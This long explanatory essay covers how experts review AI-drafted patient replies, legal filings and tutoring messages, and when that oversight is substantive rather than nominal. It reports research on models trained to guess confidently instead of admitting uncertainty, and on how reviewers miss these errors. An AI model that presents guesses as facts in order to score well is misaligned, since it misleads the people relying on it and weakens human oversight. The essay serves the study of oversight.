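# Meaningful Human Oversight of AI-Generated Content in Expert Work

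## Why experts are asked to review AI drafts

Expert review of AI-generated content means that a qualified person checks what an AI system has written before anyone relies on it. Doctors do this with replies to patients, and lawyers with documents for court. The AI system's text is the draft, and the expert who may approve, change or reject it is the reviewer. Expert review is a form of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in the system's everyday operation, for example by validating its output.

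### How drafts come to contain errors

A large language model, the AI system behind chatbots and drafting tools, learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and writes text that fits those patterns. False statements can fit them too. For example, a wrong date of birth in the usual format fits about as well as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to two stages of training.

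In the first stage of training, the model learns the patterns of the text. Kalai and colleagues relate the model's errors in writing to its errors in judging whether statements are valid. Any model that can write can also be used as a judge, because it assigns each statement a probability, and statements above a threshold can be counted as valid. This judge will misclassify some share of an even mix of valid and false statements, and the model's rate of false output is then at least roughly twice that share, even if the training text contained no errors. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the judge has no basis for telling valid statements from false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

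In the second stage, developers refine the model, often to remove such errors, and measure progress with tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to the tests teach it to guess.

The account of the first stage rests on a proof, while the account of the second rests on an argument about incentives. If that argument is right, models that lack information should often guess, and their wording should not show that they are guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models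 asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 39 percent for the complete questions. Three quarters of all the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right, but too seldom for a reader to identify the wrong answers by their tone. All five ran with their step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the error rates are weak evidence about how often a commercial drafting tool would be wrong. The finding about tone matters more to a reviewer, because a draft may present guesses and facts in the same tone.

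### A reply to a patient

Most American health systems let patients message their doctors through a secure portal attached to the electronic health record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Covid-19 pandemic increased message volume by 157 percent, that volume has stayed high since, and that answering often runs past working hours. Some health systems therefore use software to draft replies. According to Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), the software writes a draft based on the patient's message and relevant parts of the medical record, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards it before anything is sent. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, reports that its staff have written over 55,000 messages with the help of such a tool.

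A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient can send it, edit it or discard it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), an account of research that compared AI drafts with physicians' own replies, describes a message from a 32-year-old woman who takes a drug for acid reflux and is worried about constant nausea. The AI draft told her that the medication might take some adjustment in diet. The physician's reply left out the advice on diet and asked whether there was any chance that she was pregnant. The draft's advice was plausible and may have been correct, but it left out the question a doctor would want to settle first.

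Health systems have several reasons to ask doctors to review AI drafts before patients see them. One is safety. In a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, summarised by Hu and colleagues, about 7 percent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Those drafts came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and current models are much stronger. Another reason is accountability. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, point out that the law treats an AI tool as property, not a person, so the tool cannot bear a duty and people are accountable for mistakes. Patients also want the review. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients, nearly all of whom insisted that a clinician review a draft before it reaches them. Most healthcare organisations require this review, according to TechTarget's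 *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*.

In practice, these reasons require different kinds of review. A signature is enough to give an organisation someone to hold responsible, but protecting the woman with nausea requires an expert to read the draft well enough to catch the missing question.

### The same arrangement in other professions

Lawyers are also asked to review AI drafts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York court system's rules and guidance, describes how courts responded to filings that cited invented cases. They told lawyers to review AI-assisted documents carefully and, under some rules, to certify with their signature that they had done so. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine accepted AI drafts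 or substantial help with lesson plans while remaining accountable for whatever reached the class. A newsroom editor can run, rework or drop AI-written copy, as with a reporter's copy. Software developers supervise coding agents, AI systems that write code and carry out other steps of a programming task. The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) covers ten kinds of supervision, including monitoring agents while doing other work and handling their requests for approval.

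In all these jobs, people who used to write now spend more of the day evaluating. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) lists this shift among the reasons generative AI can lower productivity where people expected it to rise. Tate and Yang, writing about business reports, estimate that a document's creator once did about 80 percent of the work and its reviewer 20 percent, and that AI has roughly reversed the shares. The figures are an impression from practice, but the shift they describe makes the quality of review a pressing matter, because much of the expert's contribution must now come through review.

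### How a draft differs from a recommendation

Researchers studied how people use automated advice long before language models could draft a letter. Most of that work concerns a narrower task, in which a program produces a risk score or marks a scan as suspicious and the expert agrees or disagrees. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers typically measure reliance as the acceptance of advice. Even for simple advice, acceptance only approximates reliance, because a person may have reached the same view unaided. The experiments also need a correct answer to score each acceptance against, and Farooq and colleagues observe that a lesson plan has none. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) makes the same point about essays, which the student and the tool produce together, with no single recommendation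 to accept or reject.

A draft can contain many claims. A reply about nausea might name a side effect, recommend a change of diet and include advice on when to call the clinic, each of which can be right or wrong separately. If a draft contains ten statements, each independently 98 percent likely to be correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 82 percent (0.98^10). Nearly one such draft in five would contain an error, while a yes/no tool with the same accuracy would be wrong once in fifty cases. When one statement is wrong, the reviewer also has to find it among nine correct ones.

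A draft can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from the draft. A lawyer can look up a citation, but the draft gives no sign that a precedent is missing. *For the record*, a review of software that turns recorded consultations into clinical notes, likewise reports that omissions may be especially hard to identify, since the clinician has to notice that something is absent.

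*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Dartmouth example, shows that the unasked question about pregnancy fits a pattern. By its estimates, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while three small language models without special adaptation did so in 2 percent of their drafts. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, compared with 34 percent of clinicians' replies, so they tended to answer where a clinician would have asked. Developers can narrow this gap, since further training on examples built around what clinicians cover in their replies raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29 percent.

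Williams concludes that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, and that reviewing the output cannot satisfy the lawyer's duty even in principle. That seems too strong in the doctor's case, since a doctor may well think of pregnancy on reading the patient's age and symptom. But that thought comes from the patient's message and medical training, so a doctor who reads only the draft, checking it for mistakes, may find nothing to correct.

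Finally, a reviewer can accept part of a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used drafts and almost always edited the ones they used. In one deployment that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians sent 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no change. In the examples from another, physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. But a doctor can also rewrite the greeting and miss a problem in the advice on diet.

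This makes it hard for an outsider to score a review. Seegmiller and colleagues compare a draft with a clinician's reply to the same message, and count the content that matches (M), the content the clinician would delete from the draft (D) and the content they would add (A). Precision, M/(M + D), is the share of the draft worth keeping. Recall, M/(M + A), is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low. The best commercial model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 out of 1. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a heavy edit is weak evidence that the draft was bad.

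The calculation also requires a finished reply for comparison, which a doctor at work does not have. Williams draws a similar contrast with the software lawyers use to sort documents before a trial. Lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found because the collection is fixed, whereas there is no fixed set of things a letter could have included.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

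Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for contrary evidence, or in spite of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both familiar from aviation and other monitoring work. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they act on the system's incorrect advice. The doctor with the nausea message could fail to consider pregnancy because the draft does not mention it, or could leave in the advice on diet because it is already there. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Expertise does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's incorrect advice misled even physicians trained in AI.

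Automation bias concerns a single decision, but automation also changes the job as a whole. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes this change in process plants and aircraft, where machines had taken over routine control and people stood by in case of trouble. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks include handling abnormal situations, which takes more skill than usual. Yet skills decay without use, and working knowledge of a process develops only through practice and feedback. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may therefore no longer have the skill to take over when it fails.

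Watching a machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job well.

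The half-hour limit applies less well to reviewing drafts, because it comes from watching for rare signals, while a doctor reads a new text each time and can usually stop to think. Clicking an approval button without taking in the draft is closely comparable to filling in a log without taking in the numbers. The argument about practice applies most directly, since a doctor who edits replies all day writes fewer of them. Current evidence for it is thin and comes from a different kind of tool. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before AI assistance became routine to 22.4 percent afterward. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal to follow up.

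Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience the first ones relied on, which came from running the plants by hand. Tate and Yang raise the same concern about AI drafts. Companies are cutting or not filling the junior posts in which people learn to write such documents, and experts who resign because of the workload may be replaced by less experienced colleagues who sign off faster.

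An approval on file may mean that someone who knew what to look for reviewed the draft and judged it sound, or only that someone clicked a button. The difference depends on the reviewer, the draft and the workplace.

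## What separates substantive oversight from nominal oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines both "meaningful" and "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It is effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

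"Meaningful" seems to describe the reviewer's role and "effective" the result. But the definitions overlap, because oversight must also improve decisions to count as meaningful. A doctor who reviews AI-drafted replies with plenty of time, the full record and the authority to discard any draft would meet neither definition if the review improved none of the replies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat the two words as synonyms and ask what a reviewer needs to be effective.

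### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues say the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can usually do that reliably only if some action would avert the risk, and if the person knows about that action, can carry it out and wants to. Sterz and colleagues make each of these requirements a separate condition.

The first is causal power, which means that the reviewer "has the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. For a doctor with an AI-drafted reply, the relevant part is the message the patient receives, so a working "discard" button is enough. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. The EDPS cites a case from 2020, when the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades. Ofqual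 had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access means the reviewer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The doctor needs to know what the patient wrote, what medicines the record lists, what the drafting tool tends to get wrong and what happens after they press "send". This knowledge need not be perfect. Anchoring threatens this condition because people who have seen an answer more readily notice information that agrees with it.

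A reviewer with self-control "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then follow through. A doctor who reads a draft twice at the end of a night shift and takes nothing in has lost that self-control. Someone whose task is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander has lost it too.

Finally, a reviewer needs "intentions that are fitting for their role" or that meet some other relevant standard. In oversight, this means aiming to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due weight. A doctor who only wants to empty the inbox before going home fails this condition, and the workplace may be the reason. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their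 targets rewarded volume.

Rules that hold reviewers accountable can strengthen or weaken oversight, according to Sterz and colleagues. Having to explain a decision may make a reviewer more attentive, but a reviewer who must file a report after every rejection may approve a doubtful draft to avoid the report. Reviewers who begin with good intentions can also lose motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. The participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

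### Whether the four conditions are enough

The EDPS repeats the four conditions as necessary. Sterz and colleagues go further and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four are present.

Three of the four conditions are easy to accept as necessary. A doctor who cannot change the reply, knows nothing relevant about the patient or cannot concentrate might still prevent an error by luck, but not reliably. It is harder to show that fitting intentions are necessary. A doctor who resents the tool and discards every draft unread stops every wrong draft from reaching a patient, without ever intending to judge the drafts. Sterz and colleagues could answer that fitting intentions include concern for other interests, such as the time that a good draft would have saved. That answer is fair, but it means that an effective reviewer has to do more than reduce risk.

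Whether the four conditions are sufficient depends on what "sufficient knowledge" means. Suppose a doctor has a working discard button, the full record, a clear head and good intentions, but doesn't notice that the draft mentions a drug the patient stopped taking in March. If sufficient knowledge means having access to the facts, the doctor met all four conditions and still missed the error. If it means knowing that the draft is wrong, the conditions are sufficient, but almost trivially, since someone who knows of an error, wants to fix it and can fix it normally will.

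Sterz and colleagues lean towards the second meaning, because they say people have enough access when they know enough to achieve their objectives. An organisation must therefore find out whether its reviewers catch errors before it can confirm that they have epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. They conclude, more cautiously, that a person who meets the conditions is "generally suitable" for reducing risk. The conditions are probably most useful as a list of ways in which review can fail.

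The paper also uses the first three conditions to define moral responsibility, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this definition, a doctor who had no way to see the medication list is not morally responsible for missing a wrong drug name, even if they signed the approval.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which means doing something about it. Monitoring has three preconditions: the information must be available, and the reviewer must detect the relevant cue and interpret it correctly. For example, the draft reply to the patient with nausea left out the question about pregnancy. Her age and symptom are available if the software shows her message beside the draft. The doctor detects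 them by reading the message as well as the draft, and interprets them correctly by considering that she might be pregnant.

A reviewer can intervene only if they are able to act and the action is feasible. Ability here covers authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Feasibility depends on things like effort and time. A doctor with full authority can rewrite one reply but may not have time to rewrite sixty between appointments.

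The division helps locate a failure. If reviewers miss errors because the medication list is on another screen, telling them to be more diligent will not help. The division also allows for oversight by more than one person. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, a doctor who corrects a reply carries out real-time oversight, while a colleague who sees hundreds of drafts, notices that they rarely include a question about pregnancy, and gets the tool changed carries out systemic oversight.

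Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They list three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the pair does better than either alone. Approving a draft implies that the reviewer can at least detect its errors.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to tell a signal, here an error in the draft, from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate two qualities of a reviewer. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can detect errors. Response bias is the reviewer's tendency to report an error, given a certain amount of evidence for one.

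Suppose a reviewer receives 100 drafts, 10 of which are wrong. Stopping a wrong draft is a hit. Releasing one is a miss, which leaves an escaped error. Stopping a sound draft is a false alarm. Four hypothetical reviewers might perform as follows.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts stopped (of 10) | Sound drafts stopped (of 90) | Drafts released (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 9 | 83 |
| Reluctant to stop drafts | 5 | 2 | 93 |
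| Stops most drafts at random | 8 | 72 | 20 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both have a hit rate of 80 percent. But the random reviewer also stops 80 percent of the sound drafts, and so shows no ability to tell sound drafts from flawed ones. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after converting both to z-scores (distances from the middle of a bell curve). The careful reviewer's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and the random reviewer's is 0. The reluctant reviewer's is about 2.0, nearly as high as the careful reviewer's, but the reluctant reviewer misses more errors, mainly because they require stronger evidence before stopping a draft. More training in spotting errors would help them little, because they need a reason to stop more drafts.

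How much evidence a reviewer should demand depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the standard formula, the reviewer should stop a draft if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong draft as from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound drafts / share of wrong drafts) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

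Suppose a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong, β is 9 × 1/9 = 1. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer as sensitive as the careful one then does best by catching about 86 percent of the wrong drafts. If the tool improves and only 1 percent are wrong, β rises to 99 × 1/9 = 11, and the reviewer does best by catching about 47 percent. Out of 1,000 drafts, the number of errors that escape drops from about 14 to about 5, but the chance that any given wrong draft gets through rises from about 14 percent to about 53 percent. So a reviewer who responds sensibly to a more reliable tool will catch a smaller share of its errors.

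The model fits drafts imperfectly because somebody first has to decide what counts as wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard. Judging a reply that two good doctors would write differently requires one too. The model also has only two outcomes for a draft, stopped or released, although reviewers often edit drafts instead.

### Five hard cases

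A quick review can still be substantive, depending on what the reviewer could learn in the time. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone slams a stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker. An expert who approves a correct draft reply to a patient after three seconds may have had enough time to compare "Your appointment is on Tuesday at ten" with a calendar on the same screen. But most people read about four words a second, so three seconds is too short to read a paragraph about nausea. The patient still receives a correct reply in that case, but the review has contributed nothing to it.

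A diligent doctor who spends ten minutes on the same paragraph but cannot open the patient's record may well catch a claim that contradicts general medical knowledge, but cannot tell that the draft names a drug this patient does not take. The review is substantive for the first kind of error and nominal for the second, but the same approval covers both. The doctor can still avoid this problem by holding the reply until the record is available, since understanding one's decision situation includes knowing what information is missing.

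Nominal oversight may be hardest to recognise from outside when an expert edits style but never facts. This reviewer changes most drafts, so the approval rate is low and the review looks active. But the edits don't correct factual errors, so a wrong dose would still reach the patient. The reviewer is not necessarily at fault. A copy editor who polishes sentences is doing a copy editor's job, and if nobody else at the newspaper checks the facts, the newspaper has failed to assign that role.

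An expert who finds an error but cannot stop publication can monitor the content but not intervene. If noticing an error counted as a hit, this expert could have a perfect score while every error reached the public, so a hit must be an error that someone stopped or corrected before release. Formal authority to intervene is not enough either. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the right to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so. An expert who cannot stop publication can still report the error to the tool's developers, which may protect later readers but not current ones.

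The last case is a careful review of a system that never errs. The review fails both EDPS definitions because it has nothing to improve, but it can meet the four conditions. It has no hit rate, because there are no wrong drafts to stop, and any draft the reviewer stops is a false alarm. The review seems both substantive and a waste of time. In practice, nobody could know that the system never errs without checking it, and the reviewer would probably not stay careful. Sterz and colleagues cite the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey on "learned carelessness", in which people who rely on a dependable system for long enough without bad consequences stop paying attention to it.

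### Process, results or a counterfactual

"Substantive" could describe the steps a reviewer took, the results of the review, or what would have happened if the draft had been wrong.

The process reading is practical because an organisation can specify in advance that a reviewer must have the record open, enough time and the authority to reject, and can check afterwards whether the reviewer had them. It is also fair to reviewers, who control their own diligence but not the quality of the drafts. But people can complete the steps without any effect. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" and "The human oversight person has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". They warn that auditors who rely on such a list may assume that oversight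 is effective without checking, and that without firm standards an organisation could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible. The style editor and the diligent doctor without the record could both satisfy a fairly strict checklist.

The main argument for the second reading is that patients and clients care about results. But results depend on the drafts as well as on the reviewer. If 99 percent of drafts are sound, someone who approves everything will release sound text 99 percent of the time. One remedy is to count only the improvement over what would have happened without review. That removes the undeserved credit, but a careful reviewer of a flawless system still scores zero. It is also a poor guide to any single approval, since a good reviewer will sometimes miss a well-hidden error.

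On the counterfactual reading, oversight is substantive if the reviewer would have stopped the draft had it been wrong. This test gives the intuitive answer in all five cases. The three-second approval of a long paragraph fails and the check against the calendar passes, although both drafts were correct. The careful reviewer of the flawless system also passes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar idea called "tracking", meaning that a system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. An AI-drafted reply meets this condition if a reason to doubt the dose would have changed what the patient received. The book pairs tracking with "tracing", the requirement that the behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.

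One objection is that when a reviewer approves a correct draft, nobody can observe what the reviewer would have done if it had been wrong. Organisations can estimate this by planting errors across many drafts, but Langer, Lazar and Baum caution that empirical tests of oversight are expensive, may not carry over to other settings, and may need repeating when the system or the staff change. Another difficulty is that "wrong" covers errors that are not equally easy to catch. A doctor who would certainly stop a tenfold overdose might never notice outdated advice from a guideline that changed last year. As the calculation with β showed, even an ideal reviewer lets some errors through, and lets through a larger share of them when errors are rare.

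These objections count more against a yes-or-no verdict on a single approval than against the counterfactual itself. The sensible measure is the share of drafts with a given kind of error that review stops or corrects, beyond what would happen without it. Review is nominal for that kind of error when this share is close to zero. The reviewer must also act because of the draft's content, or someone who rejects drafts at random would qualify. The review process is then evidence of how large the share is. A missing record or a three-second approval is good evidence that it is low, while a completed checklist is much weaker evidence that it is high.

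### When requiring review does harm

A requirement for human review can also make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it precisely. Together, they implied that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

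Green's first criticism is that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably do this. The second follows from the first. If review does not protect anyone, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security, gives agencies a licence to use flawed systems, and shifts blame to the staff who operate them. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular because the score has no use if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and the court's worries about error and bias return if it is.

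If a drafting tool often gets doses wrong, a hospital could similarly defend it by pointing out that doctors check every reply. On Green's view, a tool that people must constantly override needs improvement, and the hospital should stop using it if improvement fails.

Part of the objection would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes. Some systems are unjust even when they work as intended, and Green notes that critics cite police facial recognition as an example. Good quality control makes such a system harder to oppose. Green therefore proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan before the system is used.

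Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be premature to dismiss human oversight before settling what makes it effective. They read the evidence as mixed and cite research in which people did catch a system's errors. Green also mentions such a result, in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its mistakes. The evidence on both sides has limits. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks, and little of it covers how people oversee AI systems in their actual jobs.

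This reply addresses the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not the claim that requiring oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. The EDPS largely concedes the second claim, agreeing that relying on human operators as the final safeguard risks legitimising defective systems. It recommends adding institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and banning systems that violate fundamental rights. It also discusses a proposal by Johann Laux, an Oxford researcher, for "institutionalised distrust", in which organisations plan for the possibility that reviewers may be wrong or biased. Laux's measures include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, and publishing the results of tests of how well oversight works.

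Green's pessimism about reviewers applies only partly to AI drafts. Much of it concerns agencies that adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the people who then have to correct it. A doctor reviewing a drafted reply is often better placed than those people, because the doctor can consult the patient's record and may have known the patient for years. The worry about false security remains, because a patient who learns that a doctor reviewed the reply cannot tell whether the review took ten minutes or three seconds. A hospital that has not checked whether its doctors catch errors also does not know how much protection the review gives.

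## Ways of dividing the work between experts and AI

In most of the examples so far, an AI system writes a draft and an expert decides whether to release it. Organisations can also use the expert's knowledge earlier, later or in another role, and that choice affects which errors anyone can catch. Hospitals, tutoring companies and newsrooms have tried at least five arrangements.

### Approving the sources and checking answers afterwards

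An expert can do much of the work before anyone asks a question, by approving the material an AI system may answer from. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, combines this with a check after each answer. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a first trial with 55 participants. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger trial that ran for 24 weeks with 318 patients and attendants (the people looking after the patients), five doctors and two patient coordinators.

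When a patient sends a question, the bot classifies it as medical or logistical and answers in about nine seconds, using only a knowledge base the hospital put together. If the knowledge base has no answer, the bot replies that it doesn't know. The patient sees the answer at once, marked as unverified. The operating doctor receives the question, the bot's answer and some basic facts about the patient, and says whether the answer is "accurate and complete". If the doctor selects "yes", the patient learns that an expert has verified the answer, and if "no", the patient gets a message to wait for a correction. The doctor can type the correction in any form, and the bot merges it with the original answer and sends the result without showing it to the doctor first. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 merged answers and found no mistakes in how the bot had used the corrections.

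Coordinators do the same for logistical questions. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor or coordinator. Later, a senior surgeon decides which corrections to add to the knowledge base, so the bot can use them the next time someone asks.

Restricting the bot to approved material seems to have prevented most fabrication. Sachdeva and colleagues found invented statements in answers to only five of the 1,992 messages. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports. Missing information was a more common problem. The bot had no access to patients' records, so it could not tell them which lens the surgeon would use or when to arrive. Experts marked 18 percent of the answers as wrong or incomplete, and nearly half of those were "I don't know" replies. The share marked accurate and complete rose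 from 66 percent in the first four weeks to 85 percent in the last four, as the knowledge base grew.

Approved material can also be wrong or contradict itself, and the problem then reaches everyone who asks. One doctor approved the answer that patients could wash their hair 10 days after surgery. Another corrected it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added the correction to the knowledge base. After that, the bot sometimes said 10 days, sometimes two weeks and sometimes "10-14 days". Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, instead sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*).

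Checking answers after they are sent leaves a delay before errors are corrected. CataractBot's experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer. Because the patient already has the answer, the check can only shorten the time they rely on an error. That may be good enough for a question about exercise next month. It is riskier for a question about what to eat before surgery, and patients asked more questions on the day before surgery than on any other day.

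Experts never verified about 25 percent of logistical answers, compared with about 1 percent of medical ones. Many logistical questions concerned one patient's schedule, so answering them added nothing reusable to the knowledge base and did not reduce the coordinators' future work. Yet participants in the first trial told Ramjee and colleagues that they trusted the system because experts verified it.

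A hospital can shorten the time patients may rely on an unchecked AI reply by setting a shorter deadline for review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth platform Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. This requires doctors to be on call whenever patients are chatting.

### Releasing each message

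When an expert must approve everything before it goes out, an error can reach the reader only if the expert misses it or lets it through. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this arrangement in five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching.

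The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to receive pre-written hints when they got a question wrong, and the other 74 to receive tutoring by chat. The platform randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The pupils' screens looked the same in both cases.

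In a supervised session, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. It then drafted a short message, usually a question meant to help the pupil find the mistake. Tutors could approve, edit or replace the draft, and were told to revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and each worked both with and without LearnLM.

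The researchers compared what pupils did after each kind of help, adjusting for how well the pupils had done before the trial.

| Outcome after a wrong answer | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Pupil answers any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
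| Pupil answers the first question of the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake, and about as good as each other. The most interesting result, LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage on the next topic, is uncertain. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent. In a press release, Eedi described LearnLM as "doubling the human tutor's impact" on this measure, which is a strong claim given that the true difference might be zero.

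The trial also cannot show how much the tutors' review contributed to the results, because no pupils received LearnLM's messages without supervision. The comparison with tutors working alone has a smaller problem. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the measured difference would shrink.

#### How often tutors changed the drafts

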